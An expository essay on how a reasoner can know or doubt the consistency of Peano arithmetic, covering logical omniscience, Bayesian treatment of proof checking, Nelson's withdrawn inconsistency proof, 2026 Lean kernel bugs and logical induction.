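Horsten (2021) argues in *On Reflection* that someone can come to know that PA is consistent without justifying that belief. He starts from Crispin Wright's idea of a cognitive project, a question and a method of answering it, such as finding out the time by looking at a watch. Wright holds that we are entitled to rely on a project's presuppositions if we have no good reason to think them false and any attempt to justify them would need assumptions that are no more secure.

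Horsten imagines a mathematician who fully accepts PA, with good justification, but has never considered whether it is consistent. She reflects in three stages:

1. She notices that she is disposed to believe whatever PA proves.
2. She realizes that if she derived a contradiction in PA, her commitment to it would collapse. She must now either weaken that commitment or believe that PA is consistent. Horsten thinks it would be irrational to keep complete confidence in every axiom while treating a contradiction as a real possibility.
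3. She works out that Con(PA) expresses PA's consistency in arithmetic, and comes to believe it.

The first and third stages use induction on formulas that aren't purely arithmetical, but this doesn't prove any arithmetical sentence that PA can't prove. The new belief comes from the second stage, and she has no separate justification for it. Horsten says she is entitled to it because she was already entitled to rely on it.

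She doesn't have to go this far. The philosopher Walter Dean has argued that there is nothing wrong with accepting only PA. Horsten agrees, and he also knows mathematicians who would respond to the same reflection on set theory by accepting its axioms more cautiously.

Wright's own view suggests Horsten's proposal begs the question. Wright discusses the argument that I seem to see my hands, so I have hands, so there is an external world. He says I can reasonably take the first step only if I already accept the conclusion. I may trust that there is an external world, but this argument doesn't entitle me to believe it. Similarly, PA's proofs deserve belief only if PA is consistent, so my practice of believing them can't give me a reason to think PA is consistent.

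Horsten answers that the mathematician is only making explicit what she already relied on, not inferring consistency from PA's theorems. He accepts that this works only if her belief in the axioms was already justified. If someone believes a guru merely because he assumes the guru is holy, noticing that he relies on the guru doesn't entitle him to believe that the guru is reliable.

I think this answers the charge of circularity, but it won't help anyone who doubts PA, since they would have to settle that doubt before claiming the entitlement. Frege could have gone through the same three stages with his own system before Bertrand Russell showed him in 1902 that it was inconsistent. The entitlement also depends on having no good reason to think PA is inconsistent. A mathematician who had proved P and then carefully checked a proof of ¬P would have such a reason, so she couldn't use her entitlement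 to dismiss the second proof.

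## What does logical omniscience assume?

Logical omniscience is the assumption that an agent already believes everything that follows from its beliefs, however long the derivation. Most formal theories of rational belief include this assumption, among them the logic of knowledge and the theory of probability. They therefore cannot represent a mathematician who has proved P and then learns something new from a proof of ¬P.

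### Knowledge as truth in every possible world

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka laid out the modern logic of knowledge in his book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). In the usual version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* describes, "the agent knows A" is written K(A) and means that A is true in every world the agent considers possible, given its information. For example, if someone knows that it is raining in Paris but has no news from Rome, then it is raining in Paris in every world they consider possible, but it is raining in Rome in only some of those worlds.

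Two things follow from this definition:

1. The agent knows every logical truth, because a logical truth is true in every world.
2. If the agent knows A and knows A → B, it knows B. Both A and A → B are true in all the worlds it considers possible, so B is too.

A logically omniscient agent knows every logical truth, and whenever it knows both X and X → Y, it also knows Y. Nobody has computed the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π. Let D be the statement that this digit is a 7, and suppose D is true. A program can compute the digits of π, so Robinson arithmetic (Q) proves D by a finite but impractically long calculation. Q has only a few axioms, which we can join into one sentence, A. Then A → D is a logical truth, so the agent knows it. If the agent also knows A, which only requires some basic facts about addition and multiplication, it knows D. If D is false, the same reasoning shows that the agent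 knows ¬D.

Many versions add that whatever the agent knows is true, K(A) → A, and that the agent knows what it knows, K(A) → K(K(A)). These additions don't cause a contradiction, even though Löb's theorem shows that PA can't prove Prov(P) → P for every P. K applies directly to a sentence rather than to its code number, as Prov does, so the diagonal lemma can't produce the sentence behind the Knower Paradox.

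### Probability and the same digit

In probability theory, logical omniscience means that every logical truth has probability 1 and that logically equivalent sentences have equal probabilities. So if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, given ordinary arithmetic, and a perfect Bayesian, who obeys the laws of probability exactly, must be at least as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2.

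The usual argument for these laws involves betting. An agent's probabilities are coherent if no set of bets that it considers fair would lose it money in every possible state of the world. Suppose the agent gives D a probability of 0.1, so it considers 10 cents a fair price at which to sell a ticket that pays a dollar if D is true. If D is a truth of arithmetic, and arithmetic holds in every possible state, the agent loses 90 cents in all of them. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected that this standard is implausibly strong. A bookmaker could exploit the agent just by knowing one logical fact that the agent doesn't.

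The standard also allows a coherent agent to be unsure how many volumes the Library of Congress holds, but not to be unsure what the least prime above a million is. Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), thinks that not knowing the prime should be no more irrational than not knowing the number of volumes.

### What an omniscient agent can still doubt

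Logical omniscience assumes that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, which doesn't include every truth. For example, an agent that is certain of every theorem of PA can still be unsure whether PA is consistent.

If PA is consistent, Con(PA) is true of the ordinary numbers and false in a nonstandard model M of PA + ¬Con(PA). Give the ordinary numbers a weight of 0.9 and M a weight of 0.1, and let the probability of a sentence be the total weight of the models in which it is true. Every theorem of PA is true in both models, so it gets probability 1. Equivalent sentences are true in the same models, so they get equal probabilities. The assignment is coherent, and it gives Con(PA) a probability of 0.9.

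We could have chosen any other weights. Coherence even allows an agent to be certain of ¬Con(PA). Garrabrant and colleagues list a further requirement, which they trace to Rudolf Carnap, that a good reasoner should not hold extreme beliefs about mathematics without a basis in proof. By that standard, an agent whose axioms are PA's has to give Con(PA) a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

More calculation won't make this agent more confident of Con(PA), because it is already certain, for each ordinary number, that the number doesn't code a proof of 0 = 1. We could add a rule that the probability of "for every x, A(x)" is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that A holds for all numbers up to n. But then the agent would need to know far more than what follows from PA, because it would have to be certain of every true Π1 sentence, including Con(PA) and, if it is true, Goldbach's conjecture.

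### No program can be omniscient about arithmetic

Suppose a program takes any sentence of arithmetic and outputs a probability for it. We want it to give every theorem of PA probability 1, and to make the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, as coherence requires. It can't always do both, because the diagonal lemma gives us a sentence S that PA proves equivalent to "the program gives S a probability of at most ½".

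1. Suppose the program gives S a probability of at most ½. PA can verify this by calculation, so PA proves S. The program should have given S probability 1.
2. Suppose instead that the program gives S a probability above ½. PA can verify this too, so PA proves ¬S. The program should have given ¬S probability 1, and S probability 0.

The problem remains even if the program only has to come within 0.1 of a coherent probability. We could use a sentence S equivalent to "the program's answer for S is below ½", and the same two steps would refute the program. A program can, however, keep revising its guesses so that they converge to coherent probabilities, provided it never has to report how close they are. The logical inductors of Garrabrant and colleagues work this way.

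*No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know*, a LessWrong post by cousin_it, shows how much an omniscient agent would know. An oracle that could correctly tell whether PA proves any given sentence would also solve the halting problem. This is the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops, and no program can solve it in general.

We can find out whether a program T stops by asking the oracle whether PA proves "there is a number N such that T stops after N steps".

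- If the oracle answers yes, the sentence is true, since PA's theorems are true of the ordinary numbers. So T stops.
- If the oracle answers no, T never stops. If it stopped after N steps, PA could prove this by writing out all N steps.

Conversely, we could use a device that solved the halting problem to find out whether a search for a PA proof of P ever stops, so the two devices are equally powerful. The same method works for set theory, because a program can search its proofs too. Anyone who knew exactly which sentences PA proves could therefore work out exactly which sentences set theory proves, even though set theory proves many things that PA doesn't.

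For a search that runs forever, the oracle only has to report that PA doesn't prove that the search stops. One commenter thought that a search for a PA proof of 0 = 1 was a counterexample because PA can't prove that it runs forever, but the method doesn't require such a proof. A better objection was that if PA is inconsistent, the oracle answers yes to everything and is useless. Consistency alone wouldn't be enough, though. If PA is consistent, so is PA + ¬Con(PA), but that theory proves that the search for 0 = 1 stops, so an oracle for it would answer yes and mislead us. The method needs PA to be 1-consistent, meaning that every Σ1 sentence it proves is true.

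The agent that gave Con(PA) a probability of 0.9 doesn't have such an oracle. It is certain of every theorem but need not be certain which sentences are not theorems. If it knew that 0 = 1 was not a theorem, it would know Con(PA).

Logical omniscience is less demanding for some theories. A program can decide every sentence in the theory of addition alone, so a machine with enough time could answer any question about what follows from that theory. Another question in the post was whether an undecidable formal system could be decided by an oracle too weak to solve the halting problem. Commenters found results implying that such systems exist, though the systems are highly artificial.

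### Only a bounded reasoner can be surprised by a proof

Suppose a reasoner is logically omniscient and accepts PA, and PA is consistent. If PA proves ¬P, the reasoner already believes ¬P, so if it is consistent, it never believes P and then encounters a proof of ¬P. In terms of probability, it assigned P probability 0 before anyone wrote the proof down.

A logically omniscient mind also cannot make a mistake in checking a proof, because PA settles whether any given number codes a proof of ¬P. It could still misread the page, but once it knew what the symbols were, it would know whether they formed a proof.

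If PA is inconsistent, both 0 = 1 and its negation are theorems. A coherent agent can't assign probability 1 to both, so it can't be certain of every theorem of PA, and a theory that requires this certainty can't guide the agent. The case we began with is therefore a problem for bounded reasoners, which have drawn only some of the consequences of their beliefs. Philosophers have tried to describe such reasoners in several ways.

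### Hintikka's two answers

Hintikka's first answer was to reinterpret K. According to a set of lecture notes, also called *Epistemic Logic*, he suggested reading K(A) as "A is knowable by the agent", meaning that denying A would contradict other things the agent knows. On this reading, it is not odd that K(D) holds for a digit of π that nobody has computed. But K no longer describes what the agent knows, so we still need a theory of that.

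In 1975 Hintikka proposed a second answer to the problem of logical omniscience, impossible worlds. Let D be the statement that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is 7, and suppose D is true. An agent that hasn't computed the digit may consider a world possible in which it is 3. D is false in that world, so the agent doesn't know D. No such world could exist, but the agent can't tell.

The difficulty is deciding which impossible worlds to allow. If we allow all of them, some make A true and B true but "A and B" false, so an agent could know A and know B without knowing "A and B". If every world has to obey some set of logical rules, the agent knows everything that follows by those rules from what it knows. Hintikka wanted to allow only impossible worlds whose contradictions are too deep for the agent to notice.

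His earlier work had supplied a way to measure depth. *Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (Huang 2020) explains that we can describe a world by stating which kinds of individuals exist in it and how they relate to one another. At depth 1 we consider one individual at a time, at depth 2 we consider pairs, and so on. Some of these descriptions are impossible, such as one that implies that somebody has a parent but nobody is a parent. No algorithm can identify all the impossible descriptions, but for each one there is some greater depth at which every way of adding detail to it contains an obvious inconsistency. An agent limited to depth 2 could treat a description as possible if it has no obvious inconsistency at that depth.

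This agent is limited, but it isn't much like a person. With a single relation such as "is a parent of", Huang's formula gives 4 descriptions at depth 1 and 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, at depth 2, and the agent has to rule out every obviously inconsistent one. Real people, by contrast, miss some shallow consequences and find some deep ones.

Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, argues that both of Hintikka's answers fail. He also concludes that a third answer, by Max Cresswell, amounts after repair to a list of the sentences the agent knows. That is disappointing for a theory meant to explain knowledge using possible worlds.

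### Awareness

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, in *Belief, Awareness and Limited Reasoning* (1988), kept the possible worlds and added a condition of awareness. An agent implicitly believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible, but it explicitly believes such a sentence only if it is also aware of it. "Aware" can mean "has considered" or "has managed to work out". An agent that has never thought about the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π then has no explicit belief about it.

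The filter can be any set of sentences, so the logic doesn't explain why the agent is aware of one consequence and not another. The filter also only removes beliefs, so if the worlds are all logically possible and the agent accepts PA, the agent can't explicitly believe a sentence P that PA refutes. The filter can therefore represent a reasoner that hasn't yet noticed ¬P, but not one that believes P and is about to learn that it was wrong.

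### Hacking's more realistic probabilities

Ian Hacking made a similar change to probability theory in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967). He replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as a particular person knows. A person may know A and A → B but never have combined them, so ¬B is still possible for them. Coherence then rules out only bets that would lose in every case the person still considers possible. Selling the ticket on D for 10 cents is acceptable until the seller learns which digit it is.

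I. J. Good made a related proposal, in which an agent's probabilities change as it thinks. If the agent discovers that a hypothesis h implies some evidence e, it raises the probability of e given h to 1 and adjusts its other probabilities to fit.

Garber objects that there are too many ways to make this adjustment. The agent could lower the probability of h, leave it alone, or raise it. He also complains that relativizing coherence to what a person knows about logic loses much of the mathematics that made probability theory useful. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that relaxing the rules until someone finds a proof determines what is permitted in the meantime, but not how probable an unproved statement is. If the seller hasn't computed the digit, 0.1 seems a much better probability for D than 0.9, but Hacking's condition allows both.

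### Garber's sealed sentences

Garber wanted to solve a problem that Clark Glymour had raised. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. Physicists took this as strong support for the theory. But if evidence e already has probability 1, the probability of a hypothesis h given e is the same as the probability of h, so e can't confirm any hypothesis. Garber's answer is that physicists learned a new fact in 1915, that the theory entailed the anomaly. A logically omniscient physicist would have known this as soon as anyone stated the theory.

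To let an agent learn such facts, Garber adds sentences of the form "h entails e" to its language. He treats each one as having no internal logical structure, like "it is raining", so coherence doesn't fix its probability. He imposes only one condition, based on modus ponens: if h is true and h entails e, then e is true. He proves that the agent can still be uncertain about nearly all of these sentences. The agent has to know the tautologies of propositional logic, but he considers this far from omniscience.

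His numerical example starts with e certain. The hypothesis h has probability 0.4, and so does "h entails e", distributed like this:

| | h is true | h is false |
|---|---|---|
| h entails e | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h does not entail e | 0.1 | 0.5 |

When the agent learns that h entails e, only the first row remains. The probability of h rises from 0.4 to 0.75 (0.3 ÷ 0.4).

We can use the same method for our reasoner. Let A be the conjunction of the PA axioms used in some proof of ¬P, and suppose the reasoner is certain of A. It could give P a probability of 0.9 and "A entails ¬P" a probability of 0.05. If it becomes certain that A entails ¬P, the probability of P falls to 0. If it had not been certain of A, it would have learned only that A and P aren't both true, and might have lost some confidence in the axioms instead of rejecting P.

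Garber's condition also prevents a reasoner that is certain of A from considering "A entails ¬P" more probable than ¬P. So if P has a probability of 0.999, the probability that a valid proof of ¬P exists is at most 0.001. If the reasoner is certain of P, it must be certain that no such proof exists. This is close to what we wanted, but since 0 = 1 has probability 0, the reasoner must also be certain that A doesn't entail 0 = 1. If it then found a contradiction in its axioms, it would have to update on something to which it had given probability 0, which the usual formula doesn't cover.

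van Fraassen (1988), in *The problem of old evidence*, argues that Garber's sentences don't really mean "h entails e". "Both h and e" also satisfies his condition, since it too guarantees that e is true. A symbol for "entails" should also obey some form of conditional proof, which lets us conclude that h entails e if we can always get from h to e. In probabilistic terms, if e stays certain given h under every way the agent might update its beliefs, the agent should be certain that h entails e. But ordinary updating never makes a certain sentence less than certain. Once e is known, this rule makes "h entails e" certain as well, and the original problem returns.

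Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, repeats Eells's objection that the agent is selectively blind. It is certain of one tautology because it can see the structure, yet unsure whether h entails e when the sentences inside that claim have exactly the same structure. Howson adds that "h entails e" is a Σ1 sentence of arithmetic, like Prov(P), and he finds it bizarre that a truth of arithmetic should confirm a theory of gravity. That complaint has less force for our reasoner, because it is not bizarre for a truth of arithmetic to change its beliefs about arithmetic.

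### Omniscience as an ideal

Howson prefers to keep omniscience. He follows physicists such as Harold Jeffreys and Edwin Jaynes, who treated probability as a measure of how plausible one statement makes another. If B entails A, then A has probability 1 given B, whether or not anyone has noticed the entailment. Jaynes described the theory as the operating system of a reasoning robot. On this view, omniscience, like the laws of deductive logic, is not a demand on people. Both concern what follows from what, and people do their best to work that out.

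This gives Howson a simple account of Mercury. We judge how far evidence supports a theory by comparing how probable the evidence is if the theory is true with how probable it is if the theory is false. General relativity entails the anomaly, and the rival theory made it extremely unlikely, so the anomaly strongly supports general relativity. It doesn't matter that astronomers knew about the anomaly first. When Einstein discovered the entailment, physicists could see how strong the support already was.

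The same comparison doesn't work for mathematical evidence. Suppose someone has checked Goldbach's conjecture for the first billion even numbers above 2. PA proves the result of that check, so an agent certain of PA's theorems gives the result probability 1 whether the conjecture is true or false. For that agent, the result therefore doesn't support the conjecture. The agent already gives the conjecture probability 1 if PA proves it and 0 if PA refutes it. A person who has only checked a billion cases can't use either number to decide how confident to be.

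## When is it reasonable to conclude that a proof contains an error?

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume pointed out that people can make mistakes when they apply the infallible rules of mathematics. He argued that after following a proof, we should consider how often our reasoning has misled us. The proof then makes its conclusion probable to some degree rather than certain, which is why Hume wrote that "all knowledge degenerates into probability".

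Longer proofs give weaker evidence for their conclusions. Suppose each line has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error that a careful reader misses. A proof of 100 lines has a 99% chance of containing no such error, but a proof of 10,000 lines has only a 37% chance. Mattey's *Notes on Hume's Treatise* describes Hume's view that a mathematician gains confidence in a proof by checking it again, asking colleagues, and seeing how others respond once it is published.

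Hume also argued that our estimate of our own reliability might be wrong, as might our estimate of that estimate, and so on. *Probability and Skepticism About Reason in Hume’s Treatise* quotes his conclusion that these doubts lead to "a total extinction of belief and evidence". Hume knew that people do keep some belief, and he used the argument to support his theory of causal reasoning.

The doubts don't have to add up like this. Suppose someone thinks their chance of error is either 0.5% or 1.5%, and finds the two equally likely. Their overall chance of error is 1%, the same as for someone who is sure that the figure is 1%. Doubting an estimate should lower our confidence only if we have reason to think the estimate was too optimistic.

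### A worked example

Suppose a reasoner gives ¬P odds of 1 to 1,000,000, an invented figure, and then receives a purported PA proof of ¬P. Assume that PA is sound, so ¬P is true if the proof is correct. For simplicity, assume also that the proof is correct if ¬P is true. Then either P is false and the proof is correct, or P is true and the proof contains an error.

The reasoner now checks the proof several times. A correct proof always passes a check, and a faulty one passes 1 time in 100. If the checks are independent, so that passing one makes a faulty proof no more likely to pass the next, then by Bayes' theorem each pass multiplies the odds for ¬P by 100. After three passes the odds are even, and after five they are 10,000 to 1 for ¬P.

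The checks might also all share a fault, such as misreading the same symbol, that would let this proof through even if it were wrong. If the chance of that is 1 in 10,000, a faulty proof has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing every check, however many there are. A correct proof is certain to pass them all, so the checks together can never multiply the odds that the proof is correct by more than 10,000.

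| Checks passed | Odds for ¬P if the checks are independent | Odds for ¬P with a possible shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 1 to 10,000 | about 1 to 10,100 |
| 2 | 1 to 100 | about 1 to 200 |
| 3 | 1 to 1 | about 1 to 101 |
| 5 | 10,000 to 1 | about 1 to 100 |

After five checks have found no error in the proof, a reasoner that allows for a shared fault is still about 99% sure of P and concludes that the proof contains an error. It is also about 99% sure that its checks share a fault, although it initially thought this very unlikely.

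Repeating the same checks won't change the reasoner's mind, but a different kind of check might. The reasoner should expect the proof to fail a new check that doesn't have the fault. If the proof passes, and the new check is as reliable as the old ones were supposed to be, the odds of ¬P rise to even. If the proof also passes a second new check, independent of the first, they rise to 100 to 1 in favor.

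A reasoner that gives P a probability of exactly 1 starts with odds of zero for ¬P. Multiplying those odds by 100 still gives zero, so whenever a proof of ¬P passes a check, the reasoner has to attribute the result to luck or a shared fault.

### Which reasoner is at fault?

The reasoner that is certain of P is at fault, because it would keep believing P however good the proof against it was. It can't defend this by saying that it proved P itself, since a bounded reasoner might have made a mistake in its own proof.

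The reasoner that treats its checks as independent has done the arithmetic correctly. If the checks have something in common, its mistake is similar to the first one, because it has given probability zero to a shared fault that could occur. After five checks, its odds for ¬P are a million times higher than those of the reasoner that allows for a shared fault. People who check a proof have often learned from the same textbooks, and programs that check proofs often share code.

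The reasoner that still believes P after five checks is reasonable if it had good grounds for million-to-one odds on P. A proof of P that passed the same checks could not alone have justified those odds, because the checks can't multiply the odds for P by more than 10,000 either. If the reasoner began with no opinion about P, and proofs of P and ¬P both passed, the two results would roughly cancel out.

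Both proofs might then be correct and PA inconsistent, a possibility the example excluded by assuming that PA is sound. The commenter who in 2011 gave PA a 0.995 chance of being consistent left a 1 in 200 chance that it is inconsistent, which is 50 times the chance of the shared fault. Someone with these numbers should suspect an inconsistency in PA before a fault in the checks, at least if they think a contradiction in PA would be short enough to find. They could then keep only PA's earlier axioms, as Feferman's system does.

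Most mathematicians would surely blame the checks, which suggests that they think an inconsistency in PA is much less likely than 1 in 200.

### Nelson's proof

Voevodsky (2010), in *What if Current Foundations of Mathematics are Inconsistent?*, a lecture at the Institute for Advanced Study, raised the possibility that PA is inconsistent. Messing (2011), in a comment on the video of the lecture, took it to be about how mathematics would survive the discovery of an inconsistency. Curtis Franks, whom Ostrum (2011) quotes in the same online discussion, heard the stronger claim that inconsistency is the most likely explanation of Gödel's second theorem.

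Gödel's theorem doesn't support that claim. It describes only what follows if PA is consistent, and it is true either way, so learning it shouldn't change how likely we think PA is to be consistent.

Nelson, a professor at Princeton, announced his proof of PA's inconsistency in September 2011, while he was still writing it up. He had long doubted induction. *The Inconsistency of Arithmetic* (Baez, 2011) quotes him wondering whether the number 80 to the power 5,000 exists, which is the number of ways to fill a typewritten page of 5,000 spaces using 80 symbols. Gentzen's consistency proof did not answer his doubts, because it relies on primitive recursive arithmetic, and he claimed that even a small part of that system was inconsistent.

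Baez posted the news on 27 September. He said he couldn't follow the technical part of the outline and had no idea whether the proof was correct, but he bet that it contained a mistake. He still took Nelson seriously, partly because of Nelson's earlier work in quantum field theory. Lipton (2011), in *What If Peano Is Inconsistent?*, welcomed a serious attempt whether or not it succeeded. He said he would still believe Fermat's little theorem, a basic result of number theory, even if PA turned out to be inconsistent, because cryptography relies on it millions of times a day without any sign of trouble.

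The mathematician Terence Tao replied to Baez within two hours. He said the outline was too sketchy to be a full proof, but he could reconstruct enough of it to work out where the error would be. He thought the proof was less likely to hold up than the recent report of neutrinos travelling faster than light.

Nelson's argument used a number's complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Gregory Chaitin had proved that for any consistent theory T of the usual kind, there is a limit ℓ such that T never proves that a particular number has complexity above ℓ. If T did prove this, a program could search through T's proofs for the first such proof and print the number in it. For a large enough ℓ, this program is shorter than ℓ, so the number's complexity isn't above ℓ. The program must contain a proof checker for T, so ℓ has to be larger for theories with longer checkers.

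Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz had used Chaitin's theorem to give a new proof of the second incompleteness theorem:

1. Take the numbers from 0 to 2^(ℓ+1). There are fewer programs of length ℓ or less than there are numbers on this list, so at least one of the numbers has complexity above ℓ.
2. Suppose that exactly one does. T can run all the short programs until they have printed every other number on the list, and so prove that the remaining number has complexity above ℓ. By Chaitin's theorem, this can't happen if T is consistent.
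3. So if T could prove its own consistency, it could conclude that at least two of the numbers have complexity above ℓ.
4. The same reasoning then rules out exactly two, exactly three, and so on, until there are no numbers left.

Nelson's theory couldn't prove its own consistency, so he tried to get the same result from a long series of restricted versions of the theory. In Tao's reconstruction, each version could prove that the one before it was consistent, and each ruled out one more possible count. If the series had ruled out every possible count, it would have produced a contradiction.

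Tao objected that Nelson used the same ℓ throughout. A proof checker for a restricted theory has to include a description of the restriction, and the argument needed more than 2^ℓ different restrictions, too many for all of them to have short descriptions. Some of the checkers would therefore be longer than ℓ, and Chaitin's theorem wouldn't apply to those theories with that value of ℓ. A limit that works for a theory may not work for its parts, because a part can need a longer checker than the whole.

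Nelson at first disagreed, replying on 28 September that he was working in one fixed theory, and later that day that the proofs in his argument all obeyed specific restrictions. Tao answered the next morning that a proof checker that enforced these restrictions would be too long. A checker that didn't enforce them might find a proof that broke them, which would lead to a contradiction only if the whole theory was known to be consistent. Daniel Tausk had found the same mistake and emailed Nelson. On 1 October, Nelson wrote to Tao, "You are quite right, and my original response was wrong", and withdrew his claim.

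Baez was reasonable to bet that Nelson's proof contained a mistake before anyone had agreed on what it was, since mathematicians had far more experience of faulty proofs than of contradictions in arithmetic. But Nelson needed to know what to correct, and Tao's objection identified it. Nelson had strong reason to look for a way around the objection, so his acceptance of it is strong evidence that the error was real.

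### When a proof checker accepts a contradiction

One of Lipton's readers went further than Baez, writing that even if a machine verified a proof of a contradiction in PA, people would take this as proof that the machine was broken. Something similar happened in 2026 with Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. A small part of Lean called the kernel makes the final check. Lean's logic is much stronger than PA, so a contradiction in Lean's logic wouldn't necessarily be one in PA.

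On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Extensive testing has found no exception. Lean's kernel accepted Kumar's proof, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

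Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a short proof of False, the statement that Lean uses for a contradiction. This showed that the method did not depend on the Collatz conjecture and could prove any statement, but not whether Lean's logic was inconsistent or the kernel was applying it incorrectly.

Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that the kernel was at fault. When it processed certain definitions of new data types, it dropped some of their parameters without checking them. The proof put an expression there that Lean's rules forbid. Lean normally catches such expressions before they reach the kernel, but a program can send a definition to the kernel directly. The developers wrote a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report that makes the kernel check these parameters, and released it in Lean 4.32.2 (The Lean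 Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, 2026).

Nanoda did check the expression, but it had an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's proof exploited the bugs in both checkers, because it contained something that the kernel never checked and that the older version of nanoda would accept.

The worked example assumed that the proof hadn't been chosen for its ability to pass the checks, which may not be true. If a faulty proof has a 1 in 100 chance of passing each of three independent checks, it has a 1 in a million chance of passing all three. Someone who generated a million faulty proofs could expect one to pass, and might publish only that one. A reader who didn't know about the others would greatly overestimate the evidence that the proof is correct. Checkers that reliably catch honest mistakes can be much less reliable against a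 person or program that is looking for their weaknesses.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had bugs of this kind. Six days earlier, Lean's developers had repaired another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They repaired several more in August.

One of the August bugs is close to the shared fault in the example. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as interchangeable, so it must not let anyone extract data from a proof. Otherwise two such proofs might yield 0 and 1, and Lean would conclude that 0 = 1. The kernel was supposed to prevent this by testing whether an expression was a statement, but the test returned "no" for some malformed expressions that it should have rejected. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* (2026), nanoda also accepted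 the resulting false proof. The same release required a newer version of GMP, the library Lean uses for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in earlier versions could make Lean's results wrong. Checkers that don't use GMP would catch those errors.

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reason for running several checkers, which is that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. This is a good reason, but the number of checkers alone doesn't show how much evidence they provide.

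In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities announced a day later that they had "full confidence" in it. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) says that Lean's own checker and four others had accepted the proof by 22 November, although some further runs hadn't finished.

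One of the four other checkers, lean4lean, copied its treatment of new data types from Lean's kernel, and de Moura notes in his postmortem that it therefore had the July bug too. So it isn't fully independent of Lean's checker, although Maier describes all four that way. Two of the others, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. These formal proofs help guard against programming errors. But if they also guarantee that Lean's logic is consistent, then by the second incompleteness theorem they have to assume something that can't be proved in Lean's logic.

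All of these checkers also test the same formal statement. If that statement did not correctly express the Riemann Hypothesis, the proof would not establish the hypothesis, even if every checker worked perfectly. Members of the Lean community therefore read the relevant definitions themselves and concluded that they were correct.

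## How can a bounded reasoner assign probabilities to unproved statements?

In the worked example, the reasoner gave ¬P odds of 1 to 1,000,000 before it saw the proof, and its verdict after five checks depended on that invented figure. A theory of logical uncertainty should tell a reasoner what probability to assign to a statement it has neither proved nor refuted, and how to revise that probability as it calculates.

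### What should such a theory deliver?

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, collect seventeen requirements from earlier writers. These eight matter most here:

| Requirement | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Computability | A program can produce the probabilities and keep revising them |
| Coherence in the limit | The probabilities approach values that obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every refuted sentence |
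| Approximate coherence | If two sentences exclude each other, their probabilities add up to no more than about 1, even before either is settled |
| Statistical patterns | If nothing better is available, "this distant digit of π is a 7" gets about 10% |
| Non-dogmatism | No probability gets stuck at 0 or 1 without a disproof or a proof |
| Self-trust | The reasoner expects its later probabilities to be more accurate than its present ones |
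| Inexploitability | Nobody can in practice extract unlimited money by betting against the reasoner |
| Gaifman's condition | As the reasoner checks more and more cases of a true Π1 sentence, its probability approaches 1 |

No theory can meet all eight, because computability, coherence in the limit and Gaifman's condition conflict. Suppose a program's probabilities satisfied all three. Imagine a switch controlled by the probability the program assigns to a sentence S. The switch is initially off, turns on whenever that probability rises above ⅔, and turns off whenever it falls below ⅓. By the diagonal lemma, we can choose S so that PA proves it equivalent to "the switch eventually stays off".

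1. The probability of S approaches a limit, so it can't swing between ⅓ and ⅔ forever. The switch must eventually stay in one position.
2. Suppose it stays off after day N. Then "the switch is off on every day after N" is a true Π1 sentence, so its probability approaches 1. It implies S, so the probability of S approaches 1 too, and the switch turns on.
3. Suppose it stays on after day N. Then a true Π1 sentence implies ¬S, the probability of S approaches 0, and the switch turns off.

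Both cases are contradictory. The machine that accepts every Π1 sentence until it finds a counterexample meets Gaifman's condition, but no program can extend its beliefs to coherent probabilities for all of arithmetic.

### Gaifman and Demski

The logician Haim Gaifman defined coherence for sentences of this kind in 1964. In 2004 he proposed that reasoners with limited resources need to be coherent only within a limited set of sentences, counting only the deductions that stay inside it. If the set contains A, A → B and B, the reasoner's probabilities for those three must respect modus ponens. If every proof of D runs through a million sentences outside the set, D can have a probability of 0.1 even though PA proves it.

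This describes a bounded reasoner without making it omniscient about the distant consequences of its own stock. But local coherence alone allows D a probability of 0.9 as readily as 0.1. Hacking's proposal had the same problem. Local coherence also doesn't determine how the reasoner should revise its probabilities when it enlarges its stock and finds that they are no longer coherent.

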